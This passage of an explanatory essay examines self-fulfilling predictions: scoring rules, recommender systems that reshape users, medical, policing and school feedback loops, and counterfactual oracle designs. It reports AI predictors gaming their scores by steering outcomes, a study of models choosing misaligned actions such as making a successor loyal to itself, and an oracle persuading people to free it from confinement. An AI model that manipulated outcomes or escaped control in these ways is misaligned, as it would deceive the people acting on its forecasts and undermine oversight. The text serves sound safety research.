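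This accuracy comes with a very uneven penalty. With slopes up to 1, keeping the error below 0.05 requires K = 20, and a small misreport is then penalized about 28 times as heavily near two-thirds as near one half. Keeping the error below 0.01 requires K = 100, and the ratio rises to about 17 million. Training a model on such a rule would give it almost no incentive to be accurate over much of the range. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every proper rule with this degree of accuracy has the same defect, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

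A nearly honest predictor would still favor some honest answers over others. Because G is convex, the best-scoring fixed point for a yes-or-no question is always the highest or the lowest one. An oracle trained on the exponential rule with K = 100 would give the founder a probability a little over 0.9, accurate to within about 0.01. Trained on the mirror image of that rule, it would give her a little under 0.1 with similar accuracy.

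With three or more outcomes, the remedy fails. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no proper rule can reduce the error below a certain size, which grows in proportion to the predictor's influence when that influence is small. They construct a world where the predictor can shift its report in a direction that loses little score through inaccuracy, while the true probabilities respond by moving in a direction that raises its expected score. With only two outcomes, a report can move only up or down a single line, so it has no such direction to shift in.

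### The pull towards predictable worlds

The variance term puts the core of an older worry about predictive AI into mathematical form. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a system that recommends articles and is scored on how well it predicts clicks. The system can improve its score by learning more about its users, or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. For example, a news service might make clicks more predictable by driving away readers with varied tastes.

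Krueger and colleagues distinguish whether such an incentive exists from whether a learner responds to it. An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour given unlimited capacity and training, and hidden if it would not. Changing the training method can therefore reveal a hidden incentive even when the scoring rule stays the same.

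They demonstrated this with a small test. A learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best honest prediction is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. Ordinary gradient descent passed the test, because it responds only to the loss on the current step and the benefit comes later. Population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, often failed. Learners that had made their later predictions easier scored well and were copied, especially in large populations.

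A second test shows that a learner can give up immediate reward for later reward even without selection among learners. The learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, so cooperating lowers its reward now and raises it on the next step. Krueger and colleagues set it to value only the immediate reward, which should make it defect. With Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, it still cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. A learner that usually cooperates tends to benefit from its previous move, and it wrongly credits the current one.

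Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender and repeated the experiment 20 times. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The simulation assumed that showing people an article increases their interest in its topic, so some drift in interests was inevitable. Selection for accuracy increased this drift, but only among learners that were already more than 60 per cent accurate. They also tried rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner that made one copy more predictable would not be there to benefit. This largely worked in the two small tests but not in the recommender.

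*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) applies the argument to language models understood as predictors of the world. It argues that even a model that optimizes only its current prediction has an incentive to find an answer that is self-consistent and makes the outcome close to certain. It adds that highly predictable worlds are generally not good ones, since living people are harder to predict than dead ones. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, an online essay, argues that attempts to make the world predictable can be very dangerous even if they never reach a fixed point. The founder's table is a mild example, because neither 0 nor 1 is a fixed point.

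The mathematics supports only part of this argument. The score rewards certainty, so the predictor scores as well when a startup is sure to succeed as when it is sure to fail. To conclude that the incentive favours bad outcomes, one must also assume that the near-certain outcomes the predictor can bring about are mostly bad, or that the bad ones are easier to bring about. This is plausible for a system with great influence over a complicated society, but it does not follow from the scoring rule.

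The incentive to misreport also varies greatly in strength. When the announcement has little influence on the outcome, the gain from misreporting shrinks with the square of the slope. Suppose the honest answer is 0.7 and the slope is 0.05, so the true chance moves by a twentieth of any change in the announcement. The best report then lowers the expected loss from 0.21 by only about 0.0001, and it would take tens of millions of resolved forecasts to distinguish that difference from chance. In the founder's case, announcing 0 instead of the honest 0.1, or 1 instead of the honest 0.9, lowers the expected loss by 0.04, which a few hundred forecasts would be enough to detect.

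### A model that has only seen the past

Most forecasting models learn from events that were over before training began. The models' answers could not have affected those events, so training never rewarded the models for influence. This is a good reason to doubt that rewarding accuracy always teaches a model to manipulate outcomes.

It is weaker as a prediction of what the model will do once people start reading its forecasts. Hubinger and colleagues accept that historical data gives a model no incentive to account for its own influence, but point out that it gives no incentive to ignore that influence either. The training data contains no case where the model's answer changed the outcome, or should have changed it but did not. It does contain examples of people and earlier models reasoning about the effects of their own forecasts, and a model could generalise from those.

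Oesterheld and colleagues describe the two possibilities as versions of a game. One player picks the report to match the probability of the event, and the other picks the probability that follows from the report. If the players move at the same time, only fixed points are equilibria. If the first player commits to a report knowing how the second will respond, it picks the report with the best score, and that report is usually false. Past events fit both versions equally well, because in those events the second player's move never depended on the first player's.

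Language models trained by reinforcement learning to forecast now provide some evidence. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that earned higher rewards. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that this method can bring the incentive back. Unlike ordinary gradient training, it reinforces whatever earned a high reward, including any influence that helped to earn it.

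In the training runs published so far, the model's predictions could not influence the outcomes. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports training on questions with known outcomes. The best version had an average Brier score of 0.190 on 1,265 unseen questions from the prediction market Polymarket, against 0.151 for the market. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search the web for evidence before forecasting, using 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions. Filters removed anything published after each question's cut-off date. The model's calibration error, the average gap between its stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, fell from 0.185 to 0.128. Afifi and colleagues justify their Brier reward by noting that truthful probabilities are "uniquely optimal" under it. This is correct for their questions,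 because the outcomes were already settled and no answer could change them.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) went further by training models on events that had not yet happened. Each evening, the system asks a model about 500 events due the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. It stores the answers, looks up the outcomes a day later and updates the model. Three open models became more accurate and better calibrated over eight days of this training. The models learned from outcomes that occurred after their forecasts, but the forecasts were only stored in a training log and did not affect those outcomes. Good calibration in any of these three projects is therefore little evidence of how the models would behave if their answers did affect the outcomes.

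The details of the reward would matter if developers did publish such forecasts. Afifi and colleagues and Han and colleagues both use GRPO, which has the model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. All the answers in a group are scored against the same outcome. If one of them were published and made that outcome easier to predict, similar answers in the group would gain about as much, so comparing them with the average would mostly cancel the benefit. The benefit would not cancel if each answer went to a different founder and was scored against her own startup's result. Answers near 0 or 1 would then score higher than honest ones, and training would reinforce them.

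The same thing can happen without reinforcement learning when a company chooses between products. Suppose a company tests two versions of the oracle on a thousand founders each. One tells every founder 0.9 and the other tells every founder 1. The first has an average Brier loss of about 0.09 and the second about 0.05, so the company keeps the second. Even if its developers trained both versions only on historical data, they have selected for influence by choosing the one with the better live record, much as population-based training did in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

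## What harm do self-fulfilling predictions do, and how bad could it get?

Hospitals, police forces and schools already act on predictions from models trained on old records. In medicine, a prediction that a patient will do badly can lead doctors to withhold a treatment because it is scarce, has serious side effects or seems pointless for this patient. The patient then does badly, partly for lack of the treatment, and the prediction goes into the hospital's records as correct.

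*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypothetical cancer centre to show how this can escape notice. The centre gives palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to cut back. Its researchers train a model to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. The centre then treats only patients with good predicted survival, assuming that for them the side effects are worth it. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation, so the centre now treats the patients who gain little and turns away those who would gain most.

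In an invented example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months whether or not they receive radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive six months with radiotherapy but only 20% without it. Hospitals usually judge such a model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting half. The AUC was 0.60 when everyone received radiotherapy, and it rises to 0.71 under the new policy because the two groups' survival rates now differ more. But out of every hundred patients with fast-growing tumours, twenty more die within six months.

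Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that this can happen under fairly simple conditions. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, the new policy treats only one of the two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the new policy treats the group with the better predicted outcome, and the treatment harms neither group, the AUC cannot fall after deployment, whichever old policy the hospital had. But whether patients are worse off does depend on the old policy. If the hospital used to treat everyone, some patients have lost a useful treatment, and if it used to treat no one, some have gained it. The result does not depend on the model's accuracy on past data.

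A model's AUC can also fall because the model is helping patients. Suppose doctors start giving a preventive drug to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack. If the drug works, these patients have fewer heart attacks, their rate moves closer to that of low-risk patients, and the model's AUC falls. A hospital that withdrew the model for this reason would lose a tool that was preventing heart attacks.

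In simulations that used no patient data, Van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models even when treatment effects were not extreme, and the AUC of some of these models rose by more than 0.1. They note that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI after deployment focuses on predictive performance.

### When recalibration removes the warning

A calibration check would at first detect the cancer model's error, since the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated both on the historical data and after deployment, either every patient gets the same treatment as before, or the treatment makes no difference to those whose care changed. The founder's oracle is consistent with this theorem because its answer of 0.1, though correct once announced, would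 have been wrong on data from before the oracle existed, when 40% of such startups succeeded.

But developers usually respond to poor calibration by refitting the model. After refitting on the new outcomes, the cancer model predicts 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. The centre still withholds radiotherapy from them, 20% still survive, and the model now passes the calibration check as well.

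With a different treatment threshold, the cancer centre would have two self-consistent answers. Suppose it gives radiotherapy to anyone whose predicted survival is above 30%. If the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, they are treated and 40% survive, but if it predicts 20%, they go untreated and 20% survive. A model trained at a hospital that never gave these patients radiotherapy would predict 20%, and the centre's own outcomes would confirm it.

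*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how a self-fulfilling prediction can persist after the facts behind it have changed. For example, a hospital might refuse ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival below 10%, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. If ECMO then improved enough to save these patients, the hospital would not find out, because none of them would be receiving it.

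### Measuring the effect in coma patients

Doctors' prognoses raise the same problem, and researchers have tried to measure it. Most patients who die in hospital after resuscitation from cardiac arrest do so after doctors limit or withdraw life support. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* gives the example of Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma whose doctors and family stop treatment because tests suggest severe brain damage. The decision may well be reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will know. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that stopping treatment keeps doctors from learning even when the patient would have died anyway.

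In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked 38 specialists to review the deaths of 1,431 patients at a single centre. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of these patients because of a poor neurological prognosis, and the other 564 had died of organ failure or another arrest. For each patient, a few specialists independently estimated the chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

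In 64% of cases, at least one specialist put that chance at 1% or more, and in 16% all of them did. Far fewer cases reached 10%. At least one specialist put the chance that high in 203 cases, and all of them did in 18. The median estimate was below 1%.

These are opinions about something nobody observed. The specialists knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. They had also trained in hospitals where patients with a bad prognosis are often taken off life support, so the bias under study may have shaped their judgement.

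Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, took a more direct approach by following 101 patients in German hospitals who were still comatose three days after the arrest and who kept life support for at least four weeks. A third of them had a good outcome a year later. None of the patients with two or more unfavourable test results within the first fortnight did, although some with only one unfavourable result did. Another 39 patients had life support withdrawn early, and their test results were at least as bad as those of the patients in the first group who had poor outcomes.

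So the tests seem to detect real brain damage, and self-fulfilment probably explains only part of their good record. Goetze and colleagues do not rule out self-fulfilment, since the treating doctors saw the results. Patients with one bad result and otherwise unclear signs are probably the most exposed to a self-fulfilling prognosis.

Automation could strengthen the effect. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* warns about systems that predict when treatment is futile and are then trained on the deaths that follow. It suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, although this would leave less data to train on.

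### Policing and schools

In policing, a prediction can come true without any change in how much crime people commit. Software marks an area as a likely hotspot, a commander sends extra patrols, and the patrols record offences that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, 2017) proved in a mathematical model that software trained on such records can keep sending police back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rates. In the model, including crimes reported by residents weakens this feedback loop but does not remove it.

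A randomised trial in Los Angeles found less harm than critics had feared. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three police divisions received a daily map with twenty target areas, each 500 feet square. An algorithm drew the map on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst drew it on the others. The officers did not know which had drawn it. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of those arrested between algorithm days and analyst days.

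Police made roughly twice as many arrests inside the target areas on the algorithm's days as on the analyst's, but the algorithm's areas also had more crime. Arrests as a share of crimes were 5.6% on the algorithm's days and 7.0% on the analyst's in North Hollywood, 10.7% and 10.3% in Southwest, and 8.5% and 14.9% in Foothill. The only statistically significant difference was the lower rate on the algorithm's days in Foothill.

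The trial is weaker evidence about self-fulfilment than it appears from these numbers. Officers had a map of predicted hotspots every day, so the trial compared two sources of predictions rather than predictions with none. The algorithm also learned from burglaries and car thefts, which are mostly reported by the public, and this keeps Ensign's feedback loop weak. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that pessimism may be warranted for systems that learn from arrests. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* also reports that a 2015 study of the software's Los Angeles trials had several authors with a financial stake in PredPol, the product under test.

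A Chicago programme that predicted the behaviour of individuals did worse. In 2013 the city's police listed 426 people they estimated were at the highest risk of gun violence, and local commanders decided what to do about them. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared them with similar people who were not on the list. Those on the list were no more or less likely to be victims of a shooting, but police were more likely to arrest them for one. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers may have used the list for leads to close cases. If so, the list led to some of the arrests that would seem to confirm its predictions.

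*Patrolling the Future* (2020), a student thesis, compared people on either side of the eligibility boundary and found that courts were 2.07 times as likely to clear the eligible ones of all charges. People with earlier drug arrests accounted for this result. It is consistent with police charging people on the list on weaker evidence, though the comparison can't establish that.

Self-defeating predictions can be useful, as when a school's early warning about a pupil brings help that prevents the predicted outcome. This makes the prediction less accurate, but preventing the outcome is the purpose of the warning. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that early-warning systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure.

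Schools have to know how teachers respond to risk scores. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a Wisconsin system that gave middle-school pupils a dropout risk score from 2012 to 2023. The state gave schools no instructions on how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what the schools did. If a pupil with a high score later dropped out, nobody could tell from the data whether the school had tried to help or had given up on them.

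### Why monitoring approves these predictions

An ordinary audit compares predictions with outcomes, so it will tend to approve predictions that bring about their own outcomes. King and Mertens, in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, illustrate this with police captains whose software has a bug that makes it pick hotspots at random. One captain sends extra officers to the hotspots, and they record extra crime. After a month, the predictions look good to her. A second captain changes which officers cover the hotspots, but not how many. Crime there is ordinary, so she realises the software is faulty. A third keeps officers away from the hotspots to spare them stress, and so little crime is recorded there that she notices a problem too.

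All three captains received equally worthless predictions, but the first saw no mismatch between prediction and outcome that would lead her to look for a fault. King and Mertens argue that this missing error signal distinguishes self-fulfilling predictions from others that influence their outcomes. Ordinarily, a prediction's influence makes it less likely to come true, and its failure exposes the mistake.

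A classic school experiment shows that even random predictions can come true. In a study published in 1968, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson led teachers to believe that a test had identified certain children as about to "bloom" intellectually. In fact, they had picked these children, about a fifth of the pupils, at random. Eight months later, those children had gained significantly more in IQ than the rest.

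The first captain will probably trust next month's predictions more, even though her own patrols made the last ones come true. King and Mertens call this a credibility feedback loop. It can strengthen whatever reason she first had for trusting the predictions, including a prejudice. If the software's developers also retrain it on her crime records, the predictions themselves change, which King and Mertens call an outcome feedback loop.

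Self-fulfilling predictions also make it hard to hold anyone responsible for the harm. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant whose high predicted risk of default leads to a higher interest rate, which can cause the default. The credit-scoring company can reply that it only estimated the risk, and the lender can reply that it only charged a rate to match. King and Mertens think these replies may be sincere, because both parties treat the borrower's risk as a fact that their own actions do not affect. They add that this mistake is more likely when companies separate the people who build a model from the people who use it.

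A control group would reveal the oracle's influence. Suppose the founder's oracle always announces 0.1 and has a perfect record. If it gave no prediction to 200 randomly chosen founders, about 80 of them would succeed, compared with about 20 of every 200 who heard its prediction. For medical models, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model, then compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. King and Mertens point out that people often need to act before anyone can run such a study. For a national banking system or an international crisis, there may be nothing comparable to use as a control.

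### Predictions about AI in the training data

Some of the text that language models learn from describes how AI systems behave or will behave. Training a model on many stories and warnings about deceptive AI might make it more deceptive. AI safety researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A system is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by comparing language models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each model trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and only the material about AI varied. One model trained on ordinary web text, and another trained on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The training data for two more models included synthetic documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and acted badly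 for one model and well for the other. These documents made up about 1% of the data.

They then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 had no matching documents and tested whether the effect would spread. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

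| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that good examples help is much stronger than the evidence that bad ones harm. Aligned examples cut misaligned choices sharply on both sets of questions. Misaligned examples raised them by only six percentage points on the matching questions and not at all on the others. Random choice between two actions would give 50%, so on average the models trained on ordinary text and on misaligned examples had little preference either way. The drop after filtering does suggest that ordinary text about AI has some bad influence. (The filter removed general discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines, so the result does not isolate gloomy predictions.)

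All four models then received the same further training, on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had seen aligned examples still chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary text (9% of the time against 34%). The model that had seen misaligned examples throughout training also ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. When they added misaligned examples only late in training, however, some of the harm lasted.

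Adding the aligned examples late also worked. When they were added only in the last 1% of training, the rate of misaligned choices after the further training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. Adding the examples lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

Tice and colleagues could afford only one training run for each version, and they tested what the models said they would do, not how they behaved in real tasks. They also did not try the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use after pretraining. Their experiment covers the first half of a possible feedback loop, where text about AI shapes a model's behaviour. In the second half, people would write about how that model behaved, and developers would train the next model on that writing. The predictions "AI systems deceive people" and "AI systems are honest"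 might then each become self-consistent over several generations of models, but this part is speculation.

### From a bad forecast to a catastrophe

The harms so far fall on particular patients, suspects or borrowers. Some AI safety researchers worry that a forecast could help cause a disaster across a whole society. This would require a widely trusted system, a high-stakes question with a bad self-consistent answer, and many people who act on that answer at about the same time because it is in their interest. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

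**Acting on the forecast has to be rational for each person.** People may fulfil a forecast even if they all dislike it. Hubinger and colleagues explain this using a model that predicts share prices and whose users trade on its predictions. If it predicts a fall, users sell and the price falls. The shareholders would all prefer the price to rise, but any one of them who hears that it will fall does better by selling.

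Suppose a share is worth 100 if everyone holds on and 60 if most people sell, and a shareholder can get 95 by selling at once. If q is the chance that most of the others will sell, holding is worth 100 − 40q on average, so selling is better whenever q is above 1/8. Even a shareholder who doesn't believe a forecast of mass selling has reason to sell if they think there is more than a one-in-eight chance that most of the others will act on it.

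This is the best-supported part of the argument, because it follows from the payoffs and bank runs work the same way. It applies only where people do better by doing what they expect others to do, which is not true of drivers avoiding a jam.

The harm also depends on who responds to the prediction. A government can drop a policy that is predicted to end in disaster, but thousands of shareholders have no simple way to agree not to sell. Hubinger and colleagues accept that people would reject plans with openly catastrophic forecasts, but argue that the remaining forecasts would be the ones that look good to human readers, who are poor judges of complicated futures.

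**For this harm to occur, the question must have a bad self-consistent answer.** The cancer centre with a 30% threshold shows how easily one can arise in a single institution. For larger questions, the argument relies on analogy. Suppose two hostile states consult the same system about the chance of war this year, and each would gain by striking first if war were coming. If the system announced 5%, both might stay calm, and the prediction would prove correct. If it announced 80%, each might mobilise and alarm the other, making that prediction correct too. These numbers are invented, and it is conjecture that any real crisis has two such answers.

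The system would also have to settle on the bad answer, which can happen without malice through ordinary retraining or a reward for accuracy.

**Enough people have to trust the system.** Institutions already build predictions into their routines. Some hospitals write a model's threshold into the treatment protocol, and police in Los Angeles used daily prediction maps to decide where to patrol. But these are narrow models with one kind of user, so they are weak evidence about whether whole populations would follow an AI's forecast of a crash or a war. King and Mertens's credibility loop is a reason to expect trust to grow, since each fulfilled forecast would look like another success, but they support it with reasoning and examples rather than measurements of trust.

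**Many of them have to move together.** The founder's example shows how much depends on this. Suppose some of her investors ignore the oracle and behave as if it had given no answer. Her chance of success is then an average of g(p) and the baseline of 0.4, weighted by the share of investors in each group. If half of them ignore the oracle, the only self-consistent answer is about 0.32, which is not far below the baseline. If 2% ignore it, 0.8 and 0.9 disappear, and the one remaining answer is about 0.11. (The optimistic answers are this fragile because her invented curve barely rises above the diagonal between them.)

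Independent sources of advice would therefore limit the damage in many cases. They would help less in the share example, where even people who doubt the prediction have to consider what believers will do. A single system with a very large audience, or several systems that give similar answers, could influence many people at once, though how strongly people would respond is an open question.

### Most questions are barely performative

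The main reason for doubting the catastrophic scenario is that most forecasts hardly affect what they predict. Few questions have feedback strong enough to produce several self-consistent answers. If the slope of the reaction function never exceeds some k below 1, the distance between the one self-consistent answer and the baseline b is at most

|g(b) − b| / (1 − k).

Suppose that announcing the baseline shifts the true chance by one percentage point, and that k is 0.05. The self-consistent answer is then within about 1.05 points of the baseline, so the oracle's influence hardly matters. King and Mertens observe that influence usually works against a prediction, which supports the same conclusion.

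This objection applies to most questions people ask a forecasting system, but it is weaker for the questions that matter most. People commission forecasts of bankruptcies, prices and conflicts because they intend to act on them, and in these areas they often gain by doing what they expect others to do. Ordinary harm also doesn't require strong feedback across a whole society. The cancer centre's patients lost their treatment because of one threshold in a protocol.

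The strength of the feedback can also change. In the founder's example, the slope is proportional to the share of investors who listen to the oracle. A developer who measured the oracle's influence while few investors listened to it would find almost none, but that result would no longer hold once most investors listened.

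## Can the question be put so that the answer has no influence?

If nobody read the oracle's announcement, the founder's question would have a single correct answer, the baseline of 0.4. Several researchers have therefore proposed asking an oracle what would happen if nobody saw its reply. The main difficulty is getting an oracle to answer that question when people normally see its replies.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

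The counterfactual oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), relies on a random event that occasionally hides the answer. For the founder, it would work like this:

1. She asks how likely her startup is to succeed by a certain date, and the oracle records an answer.
2. A random device that the oracle cannot influence decides whether to erase the answer. It does so rarely, say one time in 50.
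3. If the device spares the answer, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then show the answer to the founder and her investors.
4. If the device erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system keeps a copy, waits to see what happens to the startup, and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule.

The reward is I × S, where S is the score for accuracy and I is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 otherwise. When people read the answer, the reward is therefore 0 whatever the oracle wrote. When the answer is erased, it can't affect the startup, which has a 0.4 chance, so the expected squared error is (p − 0.4)² + 0.24. The 0.24 is the variance of the outcome, which p no longer affects. The best answer is therefore 0.4, and the oracle gains nothing by announcing a false 0 or 1 to make the outcome more predictable.

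Armstrong and O'Rourke considered a more dangerous system, an oracle intelligent enough to persuade its readers to release it from confinement. Under their rule, persuading them would bring it no reward, provided it cannot tamper with the automatic scoring. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) presents the same argument as a diagram with two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where nobody does. The reward depends only on the second copy, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the first.

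Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, the companies made profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. When people did see it, a company made 70% of that figure plus 60% of whatever the network had predicted. The network learned only from erased predictions, and its error on those fell to zero, but its error on published predictions did not. If a company would have made 6 with no prediction, the network predicted 6 and the company then made 7.8. (The self-consistent prediction would have been 10.5.)

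### An answer about the wrong world

The founder has the same trouble. In 49 cases out of 50, her investors read the oracle's answer of 0.4, and her chance falls to about 0.31. More training won't close this gap, because the oracle is already right about the cases that count towards its score. If developers refitted the oracle to all outcomes, read and unread, they would bring back the old problem, and the oracle's answer would fall to about 0.11.

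Heitzig objects that the counterfactual answer describes the wrong world. It assumes that the founder never learns the answer, which is false once she reads it, as she knew it would be when she asked. People consult an oracle to act on what it tells them. Heitzig concludes that a counterfactual design has to set aside questions like the founder's.

This seems right if she is deciding whether to mortgage her house, since the chance she faces is 0.31. She could work that out herself if she knew the reaction function. But if she published 0.31, her investors would react to it and her chance would fall to about 0.23, so the correction works only while she keeps it private.

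For other questions, people want to know what would happen if nobody read the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of asking an oracle to identify future risks, where the best forecast leads people to prevent the harm it describes. Suppose a dam has a 12% chance of failing if nobody repairs it and a 1% chance if engineers do, and they will repair it only if the forecast is above 5%. No published number is self-consistent. A counterfactual oracle reports 12%, and the engineers repair the dam. The forecast no longer matches the actual risk, but this doesn't matter because people wanted to know whether the dam needed repair. Heitzig's objection is therefore strongest when people want to know their actual prospects, and weak when they want to know whether to intervene.

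A simpler version leaves out the random device and puts the condition into the question. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on the Scientist AI, suggests asking for the probability of an event on the assumption that someone deletes the output immediately. It warns that the assumption must not contradict the training data. If the model gives the assumption a probability of zero, the conditional probability becomes zero divided by zero, and any answer would be as good as any other. The later design by Bengio and colleagues draws on the idea of cutting the answer off from the world, but relies mainly on how the predictor is trained.

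### Limiting what the oracle can say

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but allows only answers from a list that the operators consider safe. Armstrong had already suggested limiting an oracle to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, but warned that such an oracle could still steer people through the content of its answers. A short list makes it hard for the oracle to pass on a persuasive message. The list helps little in the founder's case, because an oracle limited to "10%" and "90%" still has two self-consistent answers.

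Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend this design for "top answer preserving" questions, whose best answer stays the same after the oracle gives it. Suppose an oracle names the share that will rise most this week, and being named adds two percentage points to a share's rise. If the leading share would have finished five points ahead of the next, naming any other share would be a mistake. If it would have finished only one point ahead, the oracle could name the runner-up and be right.

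Operators who need a longer answer can't safely split the question between two oracles unless they can check and reward the first half of the answer before asking for the second. An answer with 1,024 possibilities takes ten bits, so each oracle could supply five. But the two halves may form a harmful message together even if each is harmless alone.

### Learning from rare erasures

A counterfactual oracle learns only from the answers that the device erases, and every erasure costs someone a forecast. With 1,000 founders a year and one erasure in 50, the oracle sees 20 usable outcomes a year. Chance alone would typically move the success rate among 20 founders by 0.11 in either direction. Reducing that to 0.02 takes 600 erased answers, or 30 years. Erasing half the answers would take little more than a year, but half the founders would then get no forecast. (An oracle that could generalise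 from other kinds of question would need fewer erasures of this kind.)

The operators must also let events run their course after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle's forecast is useful only if someone tests the treatment even when nobody has read it.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes an oracle that erases answers only inside its own model of the world, where people always see a blank screen. Users still receive every answer, but the oracle must predict how people respond to a blank screen without having observed it. The paper suggests learning from times when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since that would have told them no more about the present question than a blank screen. Otherwise, the operators need to erase some real answers as a form of exploration.

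People are also likely to get round the erasures. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes point out that users who want an answer will ask again, perhaps in different words. If the founder asks again and gets a reply, her investors will read it, and the oracle will then learn from an outcome that its forecast could have influenced.

### When there is more than one oracle

Asking a second oracle after an erasure causes the same trouble, because the first oracle would then be predicting what happens when people read the second one's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators never to do this.

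Rubi and Johannes show how this can bring back self-consistent answers even if nobody breaks the rules. They imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its own answer but people did read the other's. Suppose the founder's investors consult two such oracles and react to whichever answer they can see. If the second oracle's answer is going to be 0.4, the first should predict 0.31, which changes what the second should predict, and so on down to 0.1. The only self-consistent pairs are two 0.1s, two 0.8s or two 0.9s. The pair therefore behaves like the single oracle that the design was meant to replace, even though each oracle leaves out its own influence.

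One could instead ask about a world without the oracle. People in that world would have good reason to build one, so the question has to assume that nobody can build any oracle. Rubi and Johannes think answers about such a different world could still be useful for some purposes, such as producing AI alignment research, but not for others, such as finding policies to delay advanced AI. They also see no way to train an oracle on this question, because developers cannot create a world without oracles in one case out of 50.

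They also suggest having the oracle predict what would happen if a simple program, which always gives the same probabilities, answered in its place. If this program always gave 0.5, the real oracle would give the founder 0.42, her chance after an announcement of 0.5. This produces a single answer and ends the regress. But if the program always gave 0.85, the real oracle would give 0.855, so whoever writes the program strongly influences what the founder hears.

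### Which question did the model learn to answer?

Developers who train a model only on past events do not control which of these questions it learns to answer, because its answers never affected those events. After release, a model that forecasts the actual world might give the founder 0.1 or 0.9, while one that forecasts a world without its answer would give her 0.4. Rubi and Johannes describe a third possibility, a model whose forecasts account for people consulting an oracle but not for the fact that it is that oracle. If it treats the oracle's answers as accurate, it could still reach a self-consistent answer.

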